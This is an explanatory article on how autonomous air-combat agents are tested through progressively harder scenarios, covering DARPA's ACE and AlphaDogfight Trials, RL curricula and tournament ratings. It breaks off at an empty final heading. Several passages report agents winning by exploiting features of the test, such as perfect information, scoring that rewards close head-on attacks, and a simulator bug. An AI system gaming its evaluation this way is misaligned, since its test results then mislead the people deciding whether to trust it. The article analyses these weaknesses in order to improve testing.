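# Testing autonomous combat agents in progressively harder scenarios

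## What it means to make a test progressively harder

A combat agent is software that chooses a military vehicle's manoeuvres or tactics without a person directing each action. The vehicle may be a fighter jet, a small drone that hunts other drones, or an armed ground robot. In July 2026 DARPA (2026), the US defence research agency, announced that such an agent was flying a modified F-16 in tests at a Florida air base, with a pilot on board who could take back control by flipping a switch.

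Militaries have to judge this software before using it in war, but no test can reproduce the situation they most want to know about, in which a real enemy is trying to deceive and destroy it. They therefore test in steps. A scenario is a test situation with defined starting positions, opponents, available information, rules and scoring. A scenario ladder is a series of scenarios that runs from easier to harder, or from less to more realistic. Each level is called a rung, and a gate is the condition an agent must meet to move up.

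Testers have to infer what an agent will do from the situations in which someone has watched it, because the usual way of making one produces no rulebook to inspect. That method is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which good outcomes earn the agent a reward. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes an agent trained to steer a small winged drone to within three metres of a target drone. In simulation, the agent gained points for closing the distance and for keeping the target in the middle of its camera image. It lost points for losing sight of the target, rotating violently or coming near a stall, and it received a larger bonus the sooner it intercepted the target. Training adjusted a neural network until high-scoring behaviour became common, without anyone writing down how to chase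 a drone. For fights between agents, developers often add self-play, in which the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, and this doesn't produce a rulebook either.

### The plan DARPA announced in 2019

In May 2019 DARPA announced Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme to build agents that could fly a dogfight and to find out whether pilots would trust them. In DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), the programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Dan Javorsek, said the fights would "increase in difficulty and realism" only after human pilots were confident that the algorithms could be trusted to handle simple, predictable behaviour.

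Taken literally, that gate depends on the pilots' state of mind, and pilots can trust an agent more or less than it deserves. DARPA planned for this by treating calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in a given situation, as a separate research problem. DARPA (2020) named SoarTech as the company that would develop ways to model and measure it.

DARPA chose dogfights because they are convenient to test, with a clear objective, a measurable outcome and limits set by the physics of the aircraft, even though it expected them to be rare in future wars. Dogfights happen within visual range, where the aircraft are close enough to see each other, rather than beyond visual range, where only sensors can find the opponent. Not everyone in the US military agrees that they will be rare. *Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), Naval Air Training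 Command's textbook for student jet pilots, teaches that most air battles have been won within sight of the enemy, and that jamming, restrictive rules of engagement or a moment's inattention can still bring two aircraft that close. If DARPA is right, though, the value of winning a dogfight depends mainly on how much of that ability carries over to combat at longer range.

DARPA's *ACE*, the programme's overview, states that dependence explicitly. A human would set the strategy and choose targets and weapons, while the agent would fly the aircraft. Pilots had to be able to trust the agent in fights within visual range before the programme moved on to fights beyond visual range.

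The hardware was also meant to progress in stages, from simulation to sub-scale unmanned aircraft and then to full-scale ones. In November 2020 DARPA gave five organisations contracts to take their agents from one-on-one fights to two-on-one and two-on-two. It scheduled the full-scale stage for 2023, using L-39 jet trainers, each with a safety pilot on board. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that live one-on-one dogfights were scheduled for between January and March of that year. F-16s then replaced the L-39s. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA to outfit F-16D jet fighter with artificial intelligence (AI)* describes a solicitation that asked industry to convert existing F-16s into test aircraft. The live dogfights of 2023 took place on the X-62A, a one-off research version of the F-16.

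### The model: how fighter pilots train

DARPA said it would train agents much as air forces train new fighter pilots, starting with basic manoeuvres in simple one-on-one fights. Naval Air Training Command calls its version a "building-block approach". Students first drill single elements, such as a gun pass at a crossing target. They then practise fights in which the attacker starts 6,000 feet behind the defender, and later 9,000 feet, flying both roles. Next they fly "high-aspect" fights, in which two jets meet nearly nose to nose and neither has the advantage, and finally fights of two aircraft against one.

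These sets are fully specified scenarios. Before the 6,000-foot set, the two jets fly abreast, 1.5 nautical miles apart, at 350 knots and 6,000 feet above the training floor. The set begins only when they are within 100 feet of that altitude, a tenth of a mile of that separation and 10 knots of that speed. A jet scores a kill by keeping its gunsight on the target for a total of one second.

In the two-against-one stage, the Navy raises the difficulty in a different way, by giving students less information in advance. At first they know both the starting position and the moves the opponent will make. Next they know the starting position, but the opponent may attack either of them and may switch targets. In the last exercise they know only which quarter of the sky the opponent will come from. The jets stay the same throughout, and the opponent need not fly any better.

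The US Air Force's introductory fighter course follows almost the same order. Air Education and Training Command's *Employment Fundamentals T-38C/Introduction to Fighter Fundamentals (IFF)* (2009) covers offence, defence, high-aspect fights, and then work in pairs. At the next stage, according to Cuttita's *Basic beginning for B-course students*, F-15 pilots went from one-against-one to four aircraft against an unspecified number of opponents, over 35 simulated flights and 46 real ones. DARPA's successor programme, AI Reinforcements (AIR), follows the same pattern. Its manager at the time, Brigadier General James Valpiani, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that agents would start with dogfights, go on to one-on-one fights at growing distances, and then fly two against two and four against four. He said a new human pilot may need one or two years to become proficient at four-against-four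 fights.

The comparison is a better guide to ordering agents' lessons than to judging the agents. An instructor who passes a student on the 6,000-foot set relies on long experience with other students, which shows that people who can do this can generally learn to do the next thing and that they fail in familiar ways. No comparable record exists for combat agents. An agent may also succeed because of some feature of the test that a person would hardly notice, such as receiving the opponent's exact position fifty times a second, and the next test may remove that feature.

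### What a tester can change

Difficulty is how hard a scenario is to win or complete, and testers usually measure it by how often agents fail. Realism is how closely a test matches the aircraft, sensors, opponents and confusion of real operations. Javorsek mentioned both in the same sentence, and they often increase together, but the settings testers can change affect them differently.

The most obvious setting is the opponent's skill. DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019) specified three successive opponents for a simulated contest that preceded ACE. The first had limits on its engine power, turning force and manoeuvres, the second had a limit on power only, and the third had no limits. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) instead measures an opponent's difficulty by its average win rate against one fixed,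 rule-based pilot, so an opponent rated 0.8 beats that pilot in 80% of fights. The learning agent meets tougher opponents once its own win rate against the same pilot passes a threshold. This measure is simple, but it relies on a single pilot. An opponent that exploits a quirk in that pilot will get a high rating and may be easy to beat for any agent without the quirk.

Starting position matters about as much as the opponent's skill, since an attacker who begins behind the enemy has a large advantage. *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) combines starting position and opponent skill to set the easy, medium and hard levels of its F-16 simulation, and success rates fell with each harder level. Adding aircraft changes the task itself, because wingmen have to communicate, divide up targets and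 avoid hitting each other.

A test also becomes harder when the agents have worse information. On the X-62A, Valpiani said, the agents had "perfect" information and engaged with simulations rather than live sensors. In the simulation that van Hamersveld and colleagues built for a drone interceptor, the chance that the camera software detects a target in view falls with distance, from about 40% at 150 metres to 18% at 300 by their formula. Misses come in clusters, the measured position is noisy, and every detection arrives late. As training went on, the team varied the delays, dropouts and measurement errors. Jamming, which is deliberate interference with radar or radio, makes a test harder still because an enemy chooses when the information fails. AIR's agents are to face electronic warfare at some point in their flights.

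Safety rules are the setting that people most easily forget. Navy pilots in training must stay 500 feet apart and may not fire their guns from in front of the target. Naval Air Training Command warns its students that the 500-foot habit could carry them into a real enemy's weapons in a head-on pass. An agent in a simulator need not follow such rules. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* describes one that won with close, head-on attacks of the kind human contests forbid, and notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at such close range is liable to fly into the debris. Lifting the rules makes the fight more like war, but if the simulation also leaves out the debris, the fight becomes less realistic in that respect and easier for an agent that has learned it can attack at close range without that danger.

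The two quantities diverge in this small invented example. One agent flies 100 simulated one-on-one fights at each level of a test, always against the same simulated pilot.

| Rung | Start | Opponent's aircraft | What the agent knows | Fights lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Behind the opponent | Ordinary fighter | Exact position, always | 5 |
| B | Head-on | Ordinary fighter | Exact position, always | 40 |
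| C | Head-on | Fighter with an impossibly powerful engine | Exact position, always | 75 |
| D | Behind the opponent | Ordinary fighter | Late, noisy sensor track with gaps | 10 |
| E | Head-on | Ordinary fighter | Late, noisy sensor track with gaps | 55 |

The fight gets much harder from A to B but no more realistic, since real fights can begin either way. C is the hardest rung and the least realistic, because its opponent does not exist. D is nearly as easy as A, but a developer who wants to put the agent in an aircraft with real sensors learns more from D than from C. Sorting the rungs by failures alone would give the order A, D, B, E, C, with the least realistic test last. The figures also apply only to this agent. Another agent that had not practiced on bad sensor data might lose 60 fights on D.

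The research that led to AIR had mostly increased the difficulty of its tests. DARPA's *AIR*, the programme outline, lists integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions, uncertain knowledge and deception as dimensions that earlier research had avoided.

### Teaching an agent, choosing one, fielding one

People build series of progressively harder scenarios for three purposes: to teach an agent, to choose between agents, and to gather evidence that an agent is fit to field. The same scenarios can be used for all three, so it is easy to apply a result from one purpose to another that it cannot support.

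Progressively harder scenarios used to train an agent form a curriculum. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one with four levels. The opponents first pursue random targets, then pursue the agent, then are copies of the agent (self-play), and finally are drawn at random from a pool of agents that self-play produced. The drone interceptor's curriculum had ten stages, and the agent had to succeed 75% of the time to advance. That threshold is reasonable for moving to the next lesson but too low for releasing a weapon. The agent could also repeat each stage while training changed it, so a pass shows that training worked on that stage, but not whether the agent learned to fight or only learned to beat those particular opponents. Jung and colleagues used the same fixed opponents for training and evaluation, which is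 fair for comparing training methods but leaves open how their agent would do against unfamiliar opponents.

Choosing between agents only requires ranking them. DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials to compare the strengths and weaknesses of different algorithms. It kept the trials formally separate from ACE, and taking part did not guarantee a place in that programme. A ranking does not show whether the best agent is any good. At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled just to fly the aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, but they could still have been ranked. A contest can also leave out bad sensors or jamming if they would hinder every entrant about equally, because the order would stay the same.

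The decision to field an agent depends on whether one exact version of the software, in the aircraft that will carry it, will behave acceptably in the operations its owners have in mind. Testing should therefore use scenarios the agent did not train on, in conditions close to those operations. It should also examine how the agent fails as well as how often. If an agent won 95 fights in 100 and hit its own wingman in the other five, the win rate would not show how serious those failures were.

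By September 2026, agents were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*. But in July, Valpiani had said that "many hard questions remain" about how far anyone could trust combat AI in the confusion of a real war.

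## How ladders of scenarios are built in simulation

A researcher who builds a scenario ladder has to decide what changes from one rung to the next and what the agent must do to move up. Both decisions are easy to revise in simulation, where a lost fight uses a little computing time and destroys no aircraft. The ladders in this section are training curricula, but they also matter for testing because developers often report results from the training stages as evidence of what an agent can do.

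### Fixing the order of opponents in advance

The simplest approach is to list the opponents and train against each for a set period. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) describes a four-level scheme that works this way. Agents flying an F-16 and an A-4 (an older, slower jet) each learn three separate skills: destroying an enemy, getting into position behind one, and getting away.

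In level 1, opponents have random targets. In level 2, they chase the agent and can fire at it. Level 3 is self-play, and level 4 uses a mixed pool of opponents with all the skills that level 3 produced, so the agent may meet an attacker in one fight and an aircraft that only runs away in the next. The team then freezes the finished skills and trains a "commander" network that chooses which skill each aircraft uses.

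The agent moves up when training on a level ends, regardless of how well it has fought. Requiring a certain win rate would not have worked at level 3 anyway, because an agent that fights a copy of itself wins about as often as it loses, whether both are excellent or hopeless. Emanuele Greco's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *ACE - Autonomous Combat Environment* (not to be confused with DARPA's programme), describes an extreme case. Greco trained two agents against each other with a zero-sum reward, and neither landed a shot in ten test fights.

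The four-level scheme produced working combat agents. Across 1,000 duels, the F-16's level 4 attack skill beat its level 3 version 64% of the time and lost 15%, with the rest drawn. The A-4's figures were 56% and 19%. Teams under the commander won 90% of three-against-three fights and 83% of ten-against-ten fights. However, the level 4 agent had trained against the level 3 attacker, among other opponents, so the duels are weaker evidence than they appear.

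The team did not test the curriculum's contribution separately. It compared its agents with a single network that had to learn flying and tactics together against strong opponents, and that network lost 94% to 98% of its fights. But the network lacked the curriculum, the separate skills and the commander, so any of these could explain the gap.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025), used five levels in a simpler, two-dimensional simulation, beginning with opponents that hover in place. The group also trained an agent directly on the third level, where opponents follow hand-written combat rules, and reported a "reasonable enhancement" from going through the easier levels first. This suggests that easy opponents helped the agent learn to beat the rule-based ones,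 but the comparison used that same third level, so it doesn't show how either agent would do against other opponents. The group trained the skill of escaping without the easy levels, so it evidently didn't think every skill needed them.

### Matching opponents to the learner

With a fixed list, an agent can waste time on opponents it already beats, or move up before it is ready. The scheme of May 2026 in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* instead picks opponents automatically, for two-against-two fights beyond visual range. Before each training fight, the program draws opponent $j$, whose difficulty score $D_j$ is its win rate against the fixed rule-based pilot, with probability

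$$p_j = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(-\frac{(D_j-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the target difficulty at stage $k$, $\sigma$ sets how widely the draws spread around that target, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the target is 0.5 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, an opponent with a difficulty of 0.6 is drawn about 61% as often as one with a difficulty of 0.5, and an opponent with a difficulty of 0.8 about 1% as often.

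The target then rises according to a second rule:

$$\mu_{k+1} = \min\left(0.8,\ \mu_k + 0.01\cdot \mathbf{1}[W > 0.5]\right)$$

$W$ is the learner's own win rate against the rule-based pilot, and the term $\mathbf{1}[W > 0.5]$ equals 1 if the learner wins more than half of those fights and 0 otherwise. The program checks this every 20 training fights, so raising the target from 0.4 to 0.8 takes at least 800 fights. The team capped the target at 0.8 to keep overwhelmingly strong opponents from destabilising the training. The cap applies to the centre of the draw, so a few opponents with higher scores can still appear.

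The pool starts with only the rule-based pilot. Whenever the learner passes the 0.5 threshold, the program adds a copy of it to the pool, so the method is in effect self-play with the old copies sorted by strength. Once the pool holds more than 50 opponents, the program first removes those whose difficulty is furthest from the learner's level.

The promotion rule depends only on how the learner does against the rule-based pilot. Once the learner reliably beats that pilot more than half the time, the target goes up at every check, even if the learner is losing most of its fights against its current opponents.

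The learner's win rate in training settled at about 90% after roughly 1,000 of 2,500 fights. A version trained without the curriculum, against opponents of fixed difficulty, also won often. The team attributed this to overfitting, meaning that this version had learned to beat one strategy without getting better at fighting in general. That is plausible, but the win rates can't confirm it because the two versions fought different opponents. To test the explanation, the team would have to run both against the same unfamiliar opponents. The team also ran 1,000 simulated fights between its full agent and agents trained with four rival algorithms. The full agent came out well ahead, but the team didn't include the version trained without the curriculum.

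### Setting a pass mark for each stage

In the drone interceptor's ten-stage curriculum, which Van Hamersveld and colleagues published in October 2026, the agent had to reach the 75% pass mark to advance. The program checked the agent after every 1,000 attempts. After a pass, it moved the best version so far, which was not necessarily the latest, to the next stage.

Most of the settings became harder together:

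| Setting | First stage | Tenth stage |
|---|---|---|
| Target's greatest starting distance | 60 m | 80 m |
| Target's top speed along each horizontal axis | 1 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Strongest steady wind | 0.2 m/s | 6 m/s |
| Average length of a gap in detection | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Delay before a detection arrives | 0.02 s | 0.06 s |
| Random variation in the aircraft's properties | 1% | 30% |

The team increased the starting distance to 120 metres in the middle stages, then shortened it because the simulated camera became too noisy at long range to detect the target reliably. Changing so many things at once brings the agent towards realistic conditions quickly, but if the agent gets stuck, the stage result doesn't show which change was responsible.

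The agent got stuck at the ninth stage. Its interception rate rose from about 30% to nearly 95% in the first stage. In later stages the rate typically dropped at first and then partly recovered, and after the fifth stage it never exceeded 80%. In the ninth it stayed below 75% until the computing budget ran out. The agent that the team later flew in a real aircraft had therefore never passed the ninth stage or trained on the tenth.

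The team argued that the full task is too difficult to learn from scratch, but it did not report a training run without the curriculum. It compared the agent with two conventional guidance methods that involve no learning. Pure pursuit steers straight at the target, and proportional navigation turns in proportion to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. Beating them is some evidence of the agent's ability, but it doesn't show whether ten stages were better than one. None of the three curricula comes with a clean measurement of what it added.

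### Choosing scenarios by regret

A high failure rate can mean that the agent still has something to learn, or that nobody could win the scenario. Regret separates the two. It is the gap between the best achievable score in a scenario and the score the agent actually gets:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta,\pi) = V_\theta(\pi^*) - V_\theta(\pi)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the scenario, $\pi$ is the agent, $\pi^*$ is the best possible agent for that scenario, and $V_\theta$ is the average score.

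The invented agent in the previous section lost 40 fights in 100 when it started head-on against an ordinary fighter, and 75 when the opponent had an impossibly powerful engine. Suppose the best possible agent would lose 10 to the ordinary fighter and 70 to the powerful one. If each fight not lost scores one point, regret is 30 for the ordinary fighter and 5 for the powerful one. A program that selects scenarios by regret would train the agent against the ordinary fighter, even though the agent loses to it less often. Regret is zero both for a scenario nobody can win and for one the agent has mastered.

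Regret can't be calculated exactly because nobody knows the best achievable score. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimated that score with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks together: a designer that creates scenarios, and a learner and a rival that both attempt them. It estimates regret as the rival's best score minus the learner's average score. The designer and the rival earn reward for widening that gap, and the learner earns reward for closing it. The designer therefore tends to produce scenarios that are possible, since the rival can complete them, but that the learner can't yet handle. As the learner improves, the designer has to produce harder scenarios. A similar search can look for failures in an agent that has finished training.

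Dennis and colleagues worked on simple tasks such as finding a way through a maze. In air combat the best achievable score depends on the opponent, so the designer would have to choose the opponent as part of the scenario. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the rival's skill. If both agents lose a fight that a skilled pilot would win, the estimated regret is zero, and the program passes over a scenario that the learner needs.

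### Why the training stages cannot be the examination

Testers can hold some scenarios out of training and use them to check whether an agent has general skill or only habits that work on the training stages.

The drone interceptor agent did better overall than both conventional methods on its own training stages, but this ranking did not always hold under other conditions. The team varied one condition at a time from the sixth stage's settings, with 144 simulated attempts at each value. In training, most targets had been flying away from the interceptor. The agent caught 83.3% of targets in a tail chase, but only 57.6% of those approaching head-on and 47.2% at an angle of 45 degrees, where proportional navigation did better. Against a target flying steadily at 20 metres per second, which was partly outside its training range, the agent caught 70.2% and pure pursuit caught 91.8%.

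In the same tests, the agent also sometimes lost control of its aircraft when the target started more than 150 metres away. At such distances, the software that estimates the target's position can produce values far outside the range the agent encountered in training.

Held-out scenarios vary in how much they differ from the training ones. Drawing new wind conditions and starting positions from the same ranges mainly catches agents that have memorised particular cases. A new type of opponent is a more demanding test. When the four-level team measured its commander's win rates, the opposing aircraft chose to attack 70% of the time, up from 40% in training, but they chose from the same skills the commander had trained against. A stronger test would use human pilots or opponents built by another group.

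Held-out scenarios also become less reliable as tests when they are reused. If a developer changes the agent after seeing the results and tests it again, the scenarios influence the agent even though it never trains on them, and each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Van Hamersveld and colleagues trained more than 120 agents and reported on the one that succeeded in real flight. They stopped developing others once this agent had intercepted stationary virtual targets, which a program added to the live camera image. Because those flights helped select the agent, they are not an independent test of it. The later flights against moving targets are a better test because the team had stopped changing the agent by then.

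### What happens as the simulator becomes more realistic

A held-out scenario run in the same simulator has the same simulation errors. In the four-level scheme, an aircraft inside the opponent's firing zone, a cone 3.5 kilometres long and 8 degrees wide, has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each simulation step of a hundredth of a second. An agent could therefore win a simulated fight by lining up with its opponent for only a moment, whereas a US Navy student needs a full second of aim. Changing the opponents or starting positions in the same simulator would not expose this problem.

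Greco compared similar tasks in a simplified simulator and in one with realistic flight dynamics. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached a randomly placed point in 80% of ten test runs in the simplified simulator. A PPO agent trained in the realistic one succeeded in 28% of 100 runs, despite at least a hundred times as many training steps. Agents that could also draw on recent observations succeeded in 44%. Because Greco trained new agents for the realistic simulator, these figures show that the task had become harder to learn, but not how a finished agent performs when its surroundings become more realistic.

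Removing information also had a large effect. In Greco's realistic dogfights, the stronger of two agents landed an average of 15.0 shots per fight when it received the opponent's full state, and 8.3 when it received only the geometry between the two aircraft. Each average comes from ten fights, and Greco retrained both agents for the second condition, so part of the drop may be due to a different opponent. Greco also used a single random seed (one fixed set of random choices) throughout, and another might have given different numbers.

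After the interceptor's flights, the team found a simulator bug that had made turning about twice as hard in training as it should have been. Correcting the bug without changing the agent made the simulated aircraft easier to turn, but the interception rate fell slightly because the agent had adapted to the faulty version. Varying the aircraft's properties in training probably limited the drop, since it kept the agent from depending on one exact set of flight characteristics.

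In real flight, the agent passed through the stationary virtual target in five of six attempts and came within three metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight. In earlier flights, the aircraft had sent the agent data 10 to 20 times a second, compared with 40 to 50 times a second in training, so the team had to match the two rates.

The team counted three interceptions in six attempts against a real drone whose pilot was trying to evade. The pilots took over each time to prevent a collision. Using the camera images, the team estimated the closest distances at 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres, but thought the last two were probably too high. None clearly meets the three-metre standard from the simulation, though the safety procedure made that difficult. In one of the other attempts, the interceptor chased what was probably a bird or another aircraft, which people on the ground had also mistaken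 for the target. The simulated camera had often missed the drone but had never produced a false detection.

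## Simulated tournaments and fixed sets of scenarios

An agent's own training stages are a poor test of it, so an outside tester has to supply new opponents or new scenarios. In a tournament, agents from several developers fight the organiser's agents and then each other. With a fixed set, every agent flies the same list of scenarios and gets a score on each. DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials as a tournament in 2019 and 2020, and at about the same time the US Air Force's Not-So-Grand Challenge scored agents on 72 fixed scenarios. Agents can now do more than either programme required, but ranking agents and ordering scenarios by difficulty still present the same problems.

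### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) to build the simulated arena and a series of opponents. As DeMay, White and colleagues describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), the opponents ranged from an aircraft that ignored its attacker to a trained neural network:

| Opponent | How it flew | What it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| Zombie | Straight and level at a fixed speed | A cruise missile |
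| Rosie | Small changes of height and speed at set times | One-circle flow, a basic pattern of turning fight |
| BUD FSM | Recognised the state of the fight and chose a scripted response | A novice pilot |
| AlphaMav0 | Used tactics learned through self-play | An expert pilot |

DARPA's announcement had described opponents that differed in engine power and turning force, but these four differed in how they chose their moves. Zombie and Rosie didn't react to the other aircraft at all, so an agent could beat them just by flying into a firing position. A scripted opponent could react, for instance by slowing sharply so that an attacker closing in from behind overshot.

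APL trained its self-play agents in a system called the Coliseum. The newest agent fought frozen earlier versions from a stored pool, and the system picked stronger versions more often. The system periodically calculated the agent's win rate. When the rate reached a set level, the system added a copy of the agent to the pool and moved the training task one step closer to the full dogfight.

Before the first event, APL gave the competing teams its own agents to train against, and it kept updating those agents. This helped the teams improve quickly, but it also made fights against APL's agents a weaker test of how an entrant would handle something unfamiliar.

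Eight teams took part: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. At Trial 1, in November 2019, their agents flew simulated F-15s against APL's agents. For Trial 2, in January 2020, the organisers switched to the F-16, the aircraft planned for ACE. DARPA (2020) reported that APL also supplied a more capable opponent. By then, four months into the programme, the leading agents' flying resembled basic fighter manoeuvres. The pandemic delayed the final, so APL added an online round in May in which the teams' agents fought each other.

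The final ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the teams faced APL's agents. On the second, every team fought every other team from starting positions that ranged from advantage to disadvantage. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) reports that the organisers combined the scores from both days to choose four teams for a knockout on the third. Each knockout match had 20 fights from neutral starts. Lockheed beat PhysicsAI by 13 kills to 2, and Heron beat Aurora by 17 to 2. Heron then beat Lockheed by 16 to 4 in the last match.

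Heron's agent, Falco, next fought an Air Force pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the F-16 weapons instructor course with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. Falco won all five fights, and according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020), Banger never fired a shot. Most of the fights ended within moments of the merge, the point where the two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth, by turning hard out of the plane of the fight and leading Falco down towards the minimum altitude. Aviation Week reported that fighting near this limit had once been a weakness of Heron's agents, which had broken it in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials. Heron had corrected this through training before the final.

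### What perfect information and forward gun attacks contributed

An aircraft in the arena did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet ahead and within one degree of where its nose pointed, and no bullets were simulated. At 2,000 feet, one degree is about 35 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16. If an agent's data had placed the opponent 50 feet to one side of its true position at that distance, the agent would have aimed too far off to do damage.

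The simulation gave every agent both aircraft's positions, speeds and orientations 50 times a second, without sensor noise. Falco adjusted its controls only about 10 times a second and had to predict its own path for the next three seconds to keep the target in the zone. Exact data made this planning much easier. A commentator at the final told Aviation Today (2020) that nobody has perfect information about both aircraft in a real operation.

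APL tried to give Banger equivalent information. The virtual-reality headset displayed the opponent's distance, relative height and closing speed, and an icon pointed towards the opponent when it was out of view. But Banger had to read the display, while Falco received the numbers directly. The organisers didn't run the match again with noisy data, so nobody knows how much of the margin came from this difference. The effect may have been large, since in Greco's simulated dogfights the stronger agent landed little more than half as many shots after losing its full view of the opponent.

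The scoring also favoured close attacks. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed's agent, give the damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet as

$$D(d)=\frac{3000-d}{2500}, \qquad 500 \le d \le 3000$$

A hit from 500 feet therefore did damage five times as fast as one from 2,500 feet. If two aircraft fly straight at each other at constant speed and one keeps its nose on the other throughout, that aircraft does 23% of its damage between 800 and 500 feet by this formula.

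Lockheed's agent tended to break off inside about 800 feet to get a better position for the next pass, while Falco kept closing in. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more hits in the final, but from farther away, and it often lost when Falco had little health left. If it survived the first exchange, it could generally gain the better position. Pope and colleagues suspected that they had taught the agent to value the next pass too highly by giving the aircraft ten times their normal health during training, which they did so that the agent would see more shooting.

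The 16–4 score depended partly on how each agent handled the last few hundred feet of a head-on pass. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Banger said habits from training under pilot safety rules had made such attacks harder to counter. A real enemy could also break those rules, but would have to aim an actual gun and avoid the debris.

Some of the conditions helped the human. Banger sat in a chair and didn't have to endure the g-forces of hard turns. Banger had also watched Falco's earlier fights and could change tactics between fights, while the rules barred the agents from learning during the event.

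Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the weapons instructor course 5–0. The two agents got the same score against a human expert even though one beat the other 16–4, so the human match was too easy to separate them. Five fights are also a small sample.

The trials support the conclusion DeMay and colleagues drew, that reinforcement learning can teach an agent to dogfight in simulation well enough to beat expert pilots under the trial conditions. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Javorsek likewise described the win as one in a "limited environment". The trials don't support the broader claim made before the final day by David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, that the tools were ready for weapons designers to use.

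### Ratings and circular results

A tournament produces a table of who beat whom, and organisers usually want to reduce it to one number per agent. The Coliseum did this with Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. In the common form that *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) sets out, the expected score of agent $i$ against agent $j$ is

$$E_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

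where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are their ratings. Heron won 16 of its 20 fights against Lockheed, a score of 0.8. For the formula to give 0.8, Heron's rating has to be 241 points higher. After each new fight, the program adjusts both ratings according to how far the result differed from the expected score, so an upset moves them more than a win by the favourite.

The formula assumes that skill runs along a single line. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C even more often. Real agents can break this rule. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for agents that play competitive Pokémon, includes three agents that beat each other in a circle. They appear here as P, Q and R, next to the results that the best-fitting Elo ratings would predict:

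| Match | First agent's wins in 100 games | Wins predicted from Elo |
|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 83 | 57 |
| Q against R | 83 | 57 |
| P against R | 38 | 64 |

P's rating was about 100 points higher than R's, although P lost most of its games against R. Someone who chose P for its rating would have picked the wrong agent to face an opponent like R.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) gives the exact condition under which Elo can reproduce a set of results. For any three agents,

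$$\ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}}+\ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}+\ln\frac{p_{CA}}{1-p_{CA}}=0$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the chance that A beats B. For P, Q and R the sum is about 3.7. The paper also proposes an extended rating that gives each agent several extra numbers to describe these circular relationships. It predicts results better, but it no longer puts the agents in a simple order.

Elo ratings also depend on which other agents take part, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-copies of an agent can distort them. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. All three get the same rating. If a second team then enters a copy of C, B usually beats both C and the copy, while A usually loses to both. B now has the highest rating and A the lowest, although none of the original three has changed.

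One remedy is Nash averaging, which *Mastering Multi-Drone Volleyball through Hierarchical Co-Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses to compare teams of drones. Nash averaging weights each opponent by how often a player would choose it if both sides picked agents optimally. In the example, C and its copy would share the weight that C had alone, and A, B and C would still be rated equally.

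Circles probably don't explain Heron's first place, since its agent defeated all seven rivals. They could have affected the lower places, where a team's score depended on how many opponents happened to suit its style. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) trained three generations of agents and ran 64 fights between each pair. It notes that a later generation may do worse against one opponent while its overall win rate rises, because training rewards average performance.

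Ratings from inside a training system are even harder to interpret. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), agents learned to play tag against stored earlier versions of themselves, much as in the Coliseum. Their Elo rating rose steeply for about 5,000 rounds of training and then stayed near 1,200, although the agents kept developing new strategies. The rating compared them only with those earlier versions, so it couldn't measure how well they would do against other opponents.

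### The Not-So-Grand Challenge

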